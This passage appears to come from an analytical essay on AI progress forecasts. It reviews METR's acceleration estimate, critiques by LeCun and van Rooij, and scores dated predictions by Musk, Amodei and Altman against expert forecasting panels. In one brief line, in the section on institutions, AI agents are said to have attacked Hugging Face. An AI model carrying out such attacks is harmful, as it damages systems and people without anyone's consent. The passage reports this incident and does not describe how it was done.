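That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because competitors tune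 their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. The finding on bottlenecks is the best available evidence against Thorstad's objection, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

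If the rate of progress doubled once and then stayed constant, an event ten years away would arrive in five. But an explosion of the kind Good argued for requires faster progress to produce still faster progress, and one year of data can't show whether that will happen. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but extrapolating an acceleration is riskier than extrapolating a steady trend.

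Anthropic's own statement is also partly a prediction. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects such acceleration. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

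### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun argues against language models partly by comparing their training data with what a child sees. He has calculated in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes per second through the eyes, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. This is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned by sight how objects fall, break and block one another, which people rarely write down because everyone knows it.

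The comparison shows that text is a small part of what people can learn from, but it doesn't show that the rest is necessary. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak, reason and find their way around. They may learn through touch and movement much of what other children learn by sight, so their example doesn't prove that text alone is enough.

His other argument is that errors accumulate. One wrong token can lead a language model away from any correct answer. If each token has an independent probability e of being a fatal mistake, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is:

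P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. But the length at which success falls to one half is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length that a model can manage. The formula therefore predicts METR's trend if developers keep halving the error rate. It also treats every error as fatal, whereas models can detect mistakes and go back to fix them. Claude could contribute to a proof of 17 million lines partly because Lean rejects any invalid step. LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks where nothing catches the errors, and METR found models weaker on those tasks.

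In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes building a system around a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can choose among them. The model would predict abstract features of a scene rather than every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and few decisions depend on it.

The leading companies have also moved away from the kind of system LeCun criticises by adding images and reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar video games suggests that such models can work out how a simple world behaves. Even if LeCun is right that text prediction alone will never reach human level, AI could still surpass people on schedule by combining methods.

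### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method of learning from data can produce human-like or human-level cognition in a practical amount of time, and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, including error-free examples of what people do in different situations. From these examples, the engineer must find a program of limited size that responds to situations as a person might. The program needs to succeed only slightly more often than chance. They prove that a fast general method for finding such programs would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the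 number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The question of whether every problem in NP has a fast solution, known as P versus NP, is still open. The theorem allows methods that use random choices, so its exact assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not settle the question, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow. For example, a method that needs 2^√n steps takes about 10^30 steps when n is 10,000.

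Michael Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that assumption but argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on another, unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible set of situations and responses, including sets that encode extremely hard puzzles. Human behaviour is one highly structured set, and it may be much easier to learn. Similarly, some codes are easy to break even though no fast method can break every code.

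To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to consider the inductive biases of real learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern a system tends to find first. A system whose biases suit human language might learn it quickly even if it failed on most artificial puzzles. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof that human-level AI is unachievable but leaves open whether it can be achieved.

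The theorem would also have little bearing on whether machines can surpass people, even if its proof held. It concerns programs that learn to behave as people do, but a chess program can play better than people without playing like them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results, including results that no person has produced.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Company leaders often expect that if AI surpasses people at most tasks, the effects will follow quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by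 the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

Medicine is one of their examples. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety testing. They ask whether simulation or different rules could make trials faster, and don't treat the delay as a reason to dismiss AI's effects. They criticise both people who defend existing institutions for their own sake and those who expect superintelligence to sweep them aside.

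They count many AI chief executives in the second group and cite Amodei's prediction of a century's progress within a few years. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who accepts that intelligence can't remove every delay. The disagreement is partly about how long the delays will last.

On recursive self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the results could change their view.

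Their argument about institutions is strongest where someone has to approve or adopt what AI produces, as with a new drug. It is less reassuring about effects that need nobody's permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need a regulator's approval or a company's willingness to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

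## How the leaders' dated predictions have turned out

Arguments about trends and self-improvement depend heavily on judgement, so it helps to check how the leaders' past predictions have turned out. Several of their deadlines have passed. Musk's prediction for 2025 was wrong, Amodei's forecast about his own company's code came true up to a year late, and Altman was right that AI would make discoveries in 2026. But nearly all their predictions that AI will surpass people in general are still open.

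### What makes a prediction testable

A testable prediction needs a threshold, a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. It should also have a probability, unless the speaker is certain. "AI will be smarter than people by 2027" has a threshold and a date but no resolution criterion, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

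Marcus, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describes a bet with a better criterion, made with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on a list of tasks and a deadline at the end of 2027. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built a system for it. Without that rule, Marcus could win only because no company saw a market for the task.

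To meet Legg's suggested criterion for "minimal AGI", a system would first have to pass tests of all the mental tasks that most people typically do. Then, The Decoder reports, teams of people with full access to the system would have to spend months looking for weak points and find none. This is stricter than a fixed list of tests because the teams can look for failures that the tests' designers never thought of. But if a company finishes a system in November 2027 and the search ends in May 2028, people could disagree about whether minimal AGI arrived before 2028.

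Words such as "may" and "as early as" make predictions harder to test than vague thresholds do. Altman wrote in 2025 that robots able to do physical tasks "may" arrive in 2027, so it wouldn't prove him wrong if they didn't. Giving a probability is better than saying "may", but it takes many forecasts to tell whether someone's probabilities are accurate.

### How to score a probability

In November 2026 Legg gave a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

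B = (p − o)²

- p is the probability the forecaster gave.
- o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
- B is the score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Legg will score (0.65 − 1)², or 0.1225, if minimal AGI arrives in time, and 0.65², or 0.4225, if it doesn't. The table compares him with three imaginary forecasters. The last column shows the average score each would get over many similar events if the true chance were always 65%.

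| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3175 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2275 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.4300 |

A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts well. The forecaster who says 65% has the best average score because that is the true chance, but another forecaster will score far better on any one event: the overconfident one if it happens, or the sceptic who says 20% if it doesn't.

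Few company leaders give probabilities, so most of their predictions can't be scored this way. Readers can still check whether each prediction came true on time, came true late, failed or was too vague to judge. A prediction that comes true late is false as stated, but it is more informative than one that never comes true.

### Musk and the end of 2025

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. This is the boldest of the leaders' forecasts whose deadlines have passed. When asked on X in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

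Gary Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet the day after the first forecast. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that the investor Damion Hankejh quickly raised the stake to $10 million. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus explains that he took Musk to mean AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any person can do. To win, Marcus would therefore have needed to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. Musk didn't respond in the following days, and his staff didn't answer the *Wall Street Journal* when it asked about the bet.

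Marcus would have won easily. In October 2025 the best AI agent did as well as the human professional on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-5 couldn't form lasting memories. Language models already had wider knowledge than any individual in April 2024, so if Musk meant that by "smarter", he wasn't predicting anything.

Morris reported the second half of Musk's forecast as a prediction that AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. In the transcript that Marcus quotes, Musk instead predicts that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" will probably exceed that of all humans. Marcus asked what sentient compute was. Nobody has a way of measuring it, so this part of the forecast can't be tested.

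By late 2025 Musk was telling xAI employees that the company might achieve AGI as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo. That year is nearly over and no system meets the usual definitions of AGI, although a later arrival would still be consistent with what he said. Since then, he and Altman have both said that the world is already in the singularity, but neither gave a test for it.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

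Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said the world was not far from AI "writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

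If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by a wide margin. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI was writing about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of all code would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for the forecast to be right.

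That autumn, Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied the forecast only to Anthropic, a reading it considered charitable, and still doubted that the forecast had come true.

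Anthropic's later figures support that doubt. In June 2026 the company put Claude's share at more than 80%, which Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026) describes as a share of production code. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at more than 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If the share had already been 90% in October 2025 by the same measure, Anthropic would hardly have called it "more than 80%" eight months later. The company may have changed how it counts, but the simplest reading is that the share passed 90% some time between June and September 2026, which is 15 to 18 months after the forecast rather than the predicted three to six.

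For some Anthropic engineers, the forecast that AI would write essentially all the code came true before its deadline, though it did not for the company as a whole. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months.

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei what had changed since their interview three years earlier. Amodei said the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, reports that he also said people had read too much into his forecast about code, but it still calls the forecast "clearly wrong". Amodei has a point about how people used the forecast. He had said in March 2025 that programmers would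 still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that they would have nothing to do. But he narrowed "the code" to Anthropic's code only after the deadline had passed, and an error of a year or two is large for a forecast of three to six months.

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it does not show that AI does 90% of the work. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day, as before, and Claude adds another 900, Claude writes 90% of the code but has taken over none of the engineer's work. According to Anthropic's filing, the average engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which suggests that something like this happened. If people wrote exactly 10% of that code, each would be writing more than 4.5 times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Claude's share is therefore probably well above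 90%, or the two figures count different things. Amodei said in 2025 that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code usually needs as many engineers as before.

### Altman, agents and new discoveries

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. In June he wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived.

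The prediction was largely right for programming. Agents that could edit files, run tests and correct their own mistakes came into everyday use during 2025, and Cherny stopped writing code by hand before the end of the year. It was wrong for most other office work, as the 2.5% score on freelance projects indicates. "Materially change" has no agreed measure, and Altman had said only that it might happen.

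Altman has since accepted that people are taking up AI more slowly than he expected. Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, quotes him as saying that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize". But slow uptake can't fully explain what happened in 2025, because an agent that fails 97 projects in 100 would not be very useful even to an employer eager to adopt it.

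Altman's forecast for 2026 did much better. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems able to work out new insights, and AI's mathematical results from May 2026 onwards proved him right. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists further results from ten days in November, including combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old solved with her own AI system on a laptop. It also notes that people still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and work out what the answers mean. This human role does not count against Altman's forecast, because he predicted new insights, not an independent scientist. He did not say what would count as an insight, but these results meet almost any criterion a reader could choose.

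In October 2025 Altman set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had done so. The company chose the target, defined "intern" and judged the result itself, so this success is weaker evidence than the mathematical results, which anyone with a proof checker can confirm.

### The score so far

Several websites now track whether AI predictions come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five forecasts by September 2026 and found one correct. Company leaders made three of the four failed forecasts: Musk's for the end of 2025, Amodei's about code and Altman's about agents.

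Such sites are useful for finding predictions, but readers should check each verdict against what the speaker said. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a failure because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The rise counts strongly against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether AI or a radiologist reads a scan more accurately. The site also gives the same mark to a forecast that is a few months late and one that is decades late.

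In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He took lateness into account and judged the company leaders less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took between six and 18. Amodei's forecast about code fits the slow end of that range if it applies only to Anthropic, but falls outside it if it applies to everyone.

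The table covers the leaders' dated predictions up to early December 2026. Where a leader gave a range, the deadline is the end of the range.

| Leader and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023 | AI conceivably exceeds experts in most fields | 2033 | Open |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI could seem well educated in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Probably true |
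| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | False |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | False |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | About 2032 | Open |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Superintelligence "as early as 2026" | None | Untestable |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | True for programming, false for most other work |
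| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than people at almost everything | About 2027 | Open |
| Musk, February 2025 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | Open, with no agreed test |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False for all code; up to a year late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | False, except for some engineers |
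| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields | March 2029 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI likely to produce new insights | End of 2026 | True |
| Altman, June 2025 | Robots may do physical tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, September 2025 | Models do things people cannot | 2030 | Arguably true already |
| Musk, late 2025 | AGI "as soon as" 2026 | None | Untestable |
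| Altman, December 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2035 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2027 | Open, but very unlikely |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | January 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI eliminates half of white-collar jobs | January 2031 | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | January 2036 | Open |
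| Suleyman, 2026 | AI automates all white-collar work | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Clark, 2026 | AI fully trains its own successor | End of 2028 | Open |
| Altman and Musk, 2026 | The singularity is already here | None | Untestable |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | End of 2027 | Open |

The next deadline, in January, is for Amodei's prediction about software developers. Weeks before it, OpenAI's agents were still failing three-quarters of the company's own complex coding tasks on inference, so AI would have to improve enormously by then for the prediction to come true.

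His forecast for "2026 or 2027" matters more. His statement after the Paris summit in February 2025, as quoted in a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, begins "Possibly by 2026 or 2027". He thought such systems would almost certainly arrive by 2030. A month later he told the Council on Foreign Relations he was 70% or 80% confident that in two, three or "maybe" four years there would be models that were as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields and could do any remote job. So 2027 was at the early end of his expected range.

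Amodei's definition of powerful AI makes this forecast easier to judge than most, and his company's best model still fell well short of that definition in November 2026. If Todd's finding held for longer forecasts, a prediction made in January 2025 for about 2027 would come true between 2027 and 2034. However, 18 months of data can't show whether the finding holds for longer forecasts.

### Whether the date always stays a few years away

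A common complaint is that human-level AI is always a few years away. One can test this by comparing how far a leader's predicted date has moved with how much time has passed. If the date moves a year later every year, it stays just as far away.

| Leader | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Time between them | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2025 (May 2024) | 2026 at the earliest (late 2025) | About 19 months | At least a year later |
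| Amodei | About 2027 (January 2025) | By January 2028 (January 2026) | One year | Up to a year later |
| Legg | 2028 (2011) | Before 2028 (November 2026) | 15 years | Almost none |
| Hassabis | 2031 to 2036 (January 2026) | 2028 to 2029 (October 2026) | Nine months | Two to eight years earlier |

The complaint fits Musk's date for AGI, though he also moved it earlier at one point. He had expected AGI in 2029, and Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet against him. In 2024 Musk moved the date up to 2025, then postponed it when that year was nearly over. His date for AI surpassing all humans combined has stayed at 2029 or 2030.

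Amodei's case is harder to judge because his threshold also changed. In January 2025 it was almost everything people do, and a year later it was Nobel-level research in several fields. A later date for an easier threshold reflects worse on a forecaster than the table suggests. But "within two years" is an upper limit, and he may have expected the result sooner.

Legg is the best counterexample. Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes his 2009 forecast, which put the most likely date for AGI in the mid-2020s and the average at about 2028. He has kept close to that ever since, and 2028 is now little more than a year away. Marcus has alleged that Legg kept the date by lowering the threshold. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if his original forecast was about the whole range of human abilities, its date has in effect slipped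 to the early 2030s. He may also be wrong, even though he has kept to roughly the same date for 17 years.

Unlike Musk, who has pushed his dates back, Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did. In January 2026 he spoke of five to ten years, but by October he expected it in two to three, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He has kept his demanding definition of AGI, so a looser definition can't explain the earlier date.

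The complaint is much older than these companies, and early predictions justified it. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted with his colleague Allen Newell in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 30 years late. When a computer first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important and how much human help is allowed, but none had done so by 1968. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but they still can't more than sixty years later.

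Machines did the particular tasks he named later than he predicted, and his forecast about work in general was false. He seems to have assumed that a machine able to play championship chess would be nearly able to do everything else. People who expect AI to surpass humans in general soon after the proofs of 2026 are making a similar assumption, although today's models can do far more kinds of task than a chess program could.

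In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years in the future. Forecasts of "about twenty years" made in the 1960s and the 2000s can't all have been right. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters choose a date just before their own death.

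Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data still show that past forecasters were unreliable, but not that those forecasters lacked expertise or that human-level AI will never arrive.

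Today's leaders mostly name dates two to ten years away, much nearer than the ones Armstrong and Sotala found most common. Unlike Simon, they can also point to measurements of steady progress on many tasks. Neither difference means their dates are right, but two can be checked at the end of 2027, when Legg's deadline and Amodei's first deadline for general superiority both fall.

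## How independent forecasters and sceptics have done on similar questions

The leaders' errors count against them only if other people did better. Sceptics did better at predicting whether AI would surpass people in general by the end of 2025. But AI has reached particular test scores and solved particular problems much sooner than most independent forecasters expected.

### The 2022 tournament

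In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Its 169 participants included experts on these subjects and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly about world politics. Three years later, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

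| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the question about the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

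The participants were too optimistic about at least one technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula.

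### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 initial experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who worked in industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

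Panelists answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, which the institute grades using the Brier score. For a quantity, such as next year's best result on a benchmark, they give three values that they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations. Every question has a resolution criterion, except a few that are too subjective to settle.

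In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. Amodei had said in May 2025 that AI might raise overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

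In these forecasts, most experts disagreed with the leaders, but it was too early to tell who was right. The experts also disagreed with one another, which accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Members who worked in industry made much the same forecasts as economists and computer scientists.

### The mistake about "rapid progress"

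Murphy and colleagues' most quoted figure was a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. They described three possible futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the moderate one, an effective collaborator. In the rapid one, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. A single AI agent can write a prize-winning novel and turn it into a film, and robots can do the washing-up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

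Critics noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each future, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality, rather than how likely each future was. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but only the second thinks "rapid" could win a majority. If the answers are expected shares, an answer of 23% is compatible with any probability from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid".

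The institute defended asking about other panelists' judgements, because this let it reward honest answers when no outside data could settle the question. But it accepted the criticism of how it had reported the result, and in late November 2025 it corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not change the finding about the leaders, which also rested on many other questions, but the 23% is not the experts' probability that the leaders are right.

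Critics also complained that even the slow future included a lot of progress, such as robots that load dishwashers in some homes, so panelists who expected less had no option that fit their view. One of the researchers replied that they could still choose "slow" as the closest match. Part of the description has also become outdated. In the slow future, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by late 2026 this was no longer true in mathematics.

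### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about 30% or less.

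Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 14 months after that survey closed. Most of the panel expected a much longer wait, although the early proof doesn't by itself make a forecast of 60% by 2040 wrong. Some of the low forecasts came with reasons that now look mistaken. One expert wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this sort of creative mathematical work.

Other panelists gave low forecasts because of the prize rules. Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It took more than seven years to award the prize for the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture. Under the panel's resolution criterion, Clay must credibly report a solution, and a majority of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI. Alpöge has already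 acknowledged the help, saying he found the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

Clay has not yet accepted the proof for the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a computer check isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand the argument. If the panel's question must wait for Clay's full process, it will resolve "no" for 2027. The experts' 10% forecast would then have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though AI had helped to solve the problem more than a year before the deadline.

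The superforecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel's report, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the two-year rule almost ruled out 2027. A remark Hassabis made in January 2025 influenced his forecast most. Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might be a year to a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which press reports later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he gave the remark more weight than most panelists did.

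OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, only about two months after the end of Hassabis's range, though he had expected a different company to solve it. On this question, people who took him seriously made better forecasts than people who dismissed him.

Outside the panel, 230 people on the forecasting website Metaculus answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and in late 2025 their combined forecast was a 38% chance that it would. Metaculus forecasters did very well on an easier question with a short deadline of July 2025, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023). Their final forecast was 0.1%, and no AI system had solved one by then.

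### The panel's dates for AGI

The panel forecast a date for AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
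- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the dates assume AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%, and their chance by 2039 is about 20%.

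Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Legg gives minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028. Different definitions explain part of the gap between these forecasts and the panel's. The panel's AGI must beat highly skilled professionals in every desk job, while Legg's need only do what most people can. But Hassabis's definition is also demanding, so he and the median expert really disagree by about twenty years.

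The survey closed before AI's run of mathematical results and the attack on Hugging Face. By then, AI had already nearly reached the level experts forecast for the end of 2026 on one question, which asked about the longest software tasks AI would complete with 80% reliability. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

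The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. From Mythos Preview's result, eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away. Even at the slowest of METR's three doubling rates, 196 days, AI would get there around January 2027. (METR calculated those rates for tasks completed half the time, so this assumes that the 80% measure grows equally fast.)

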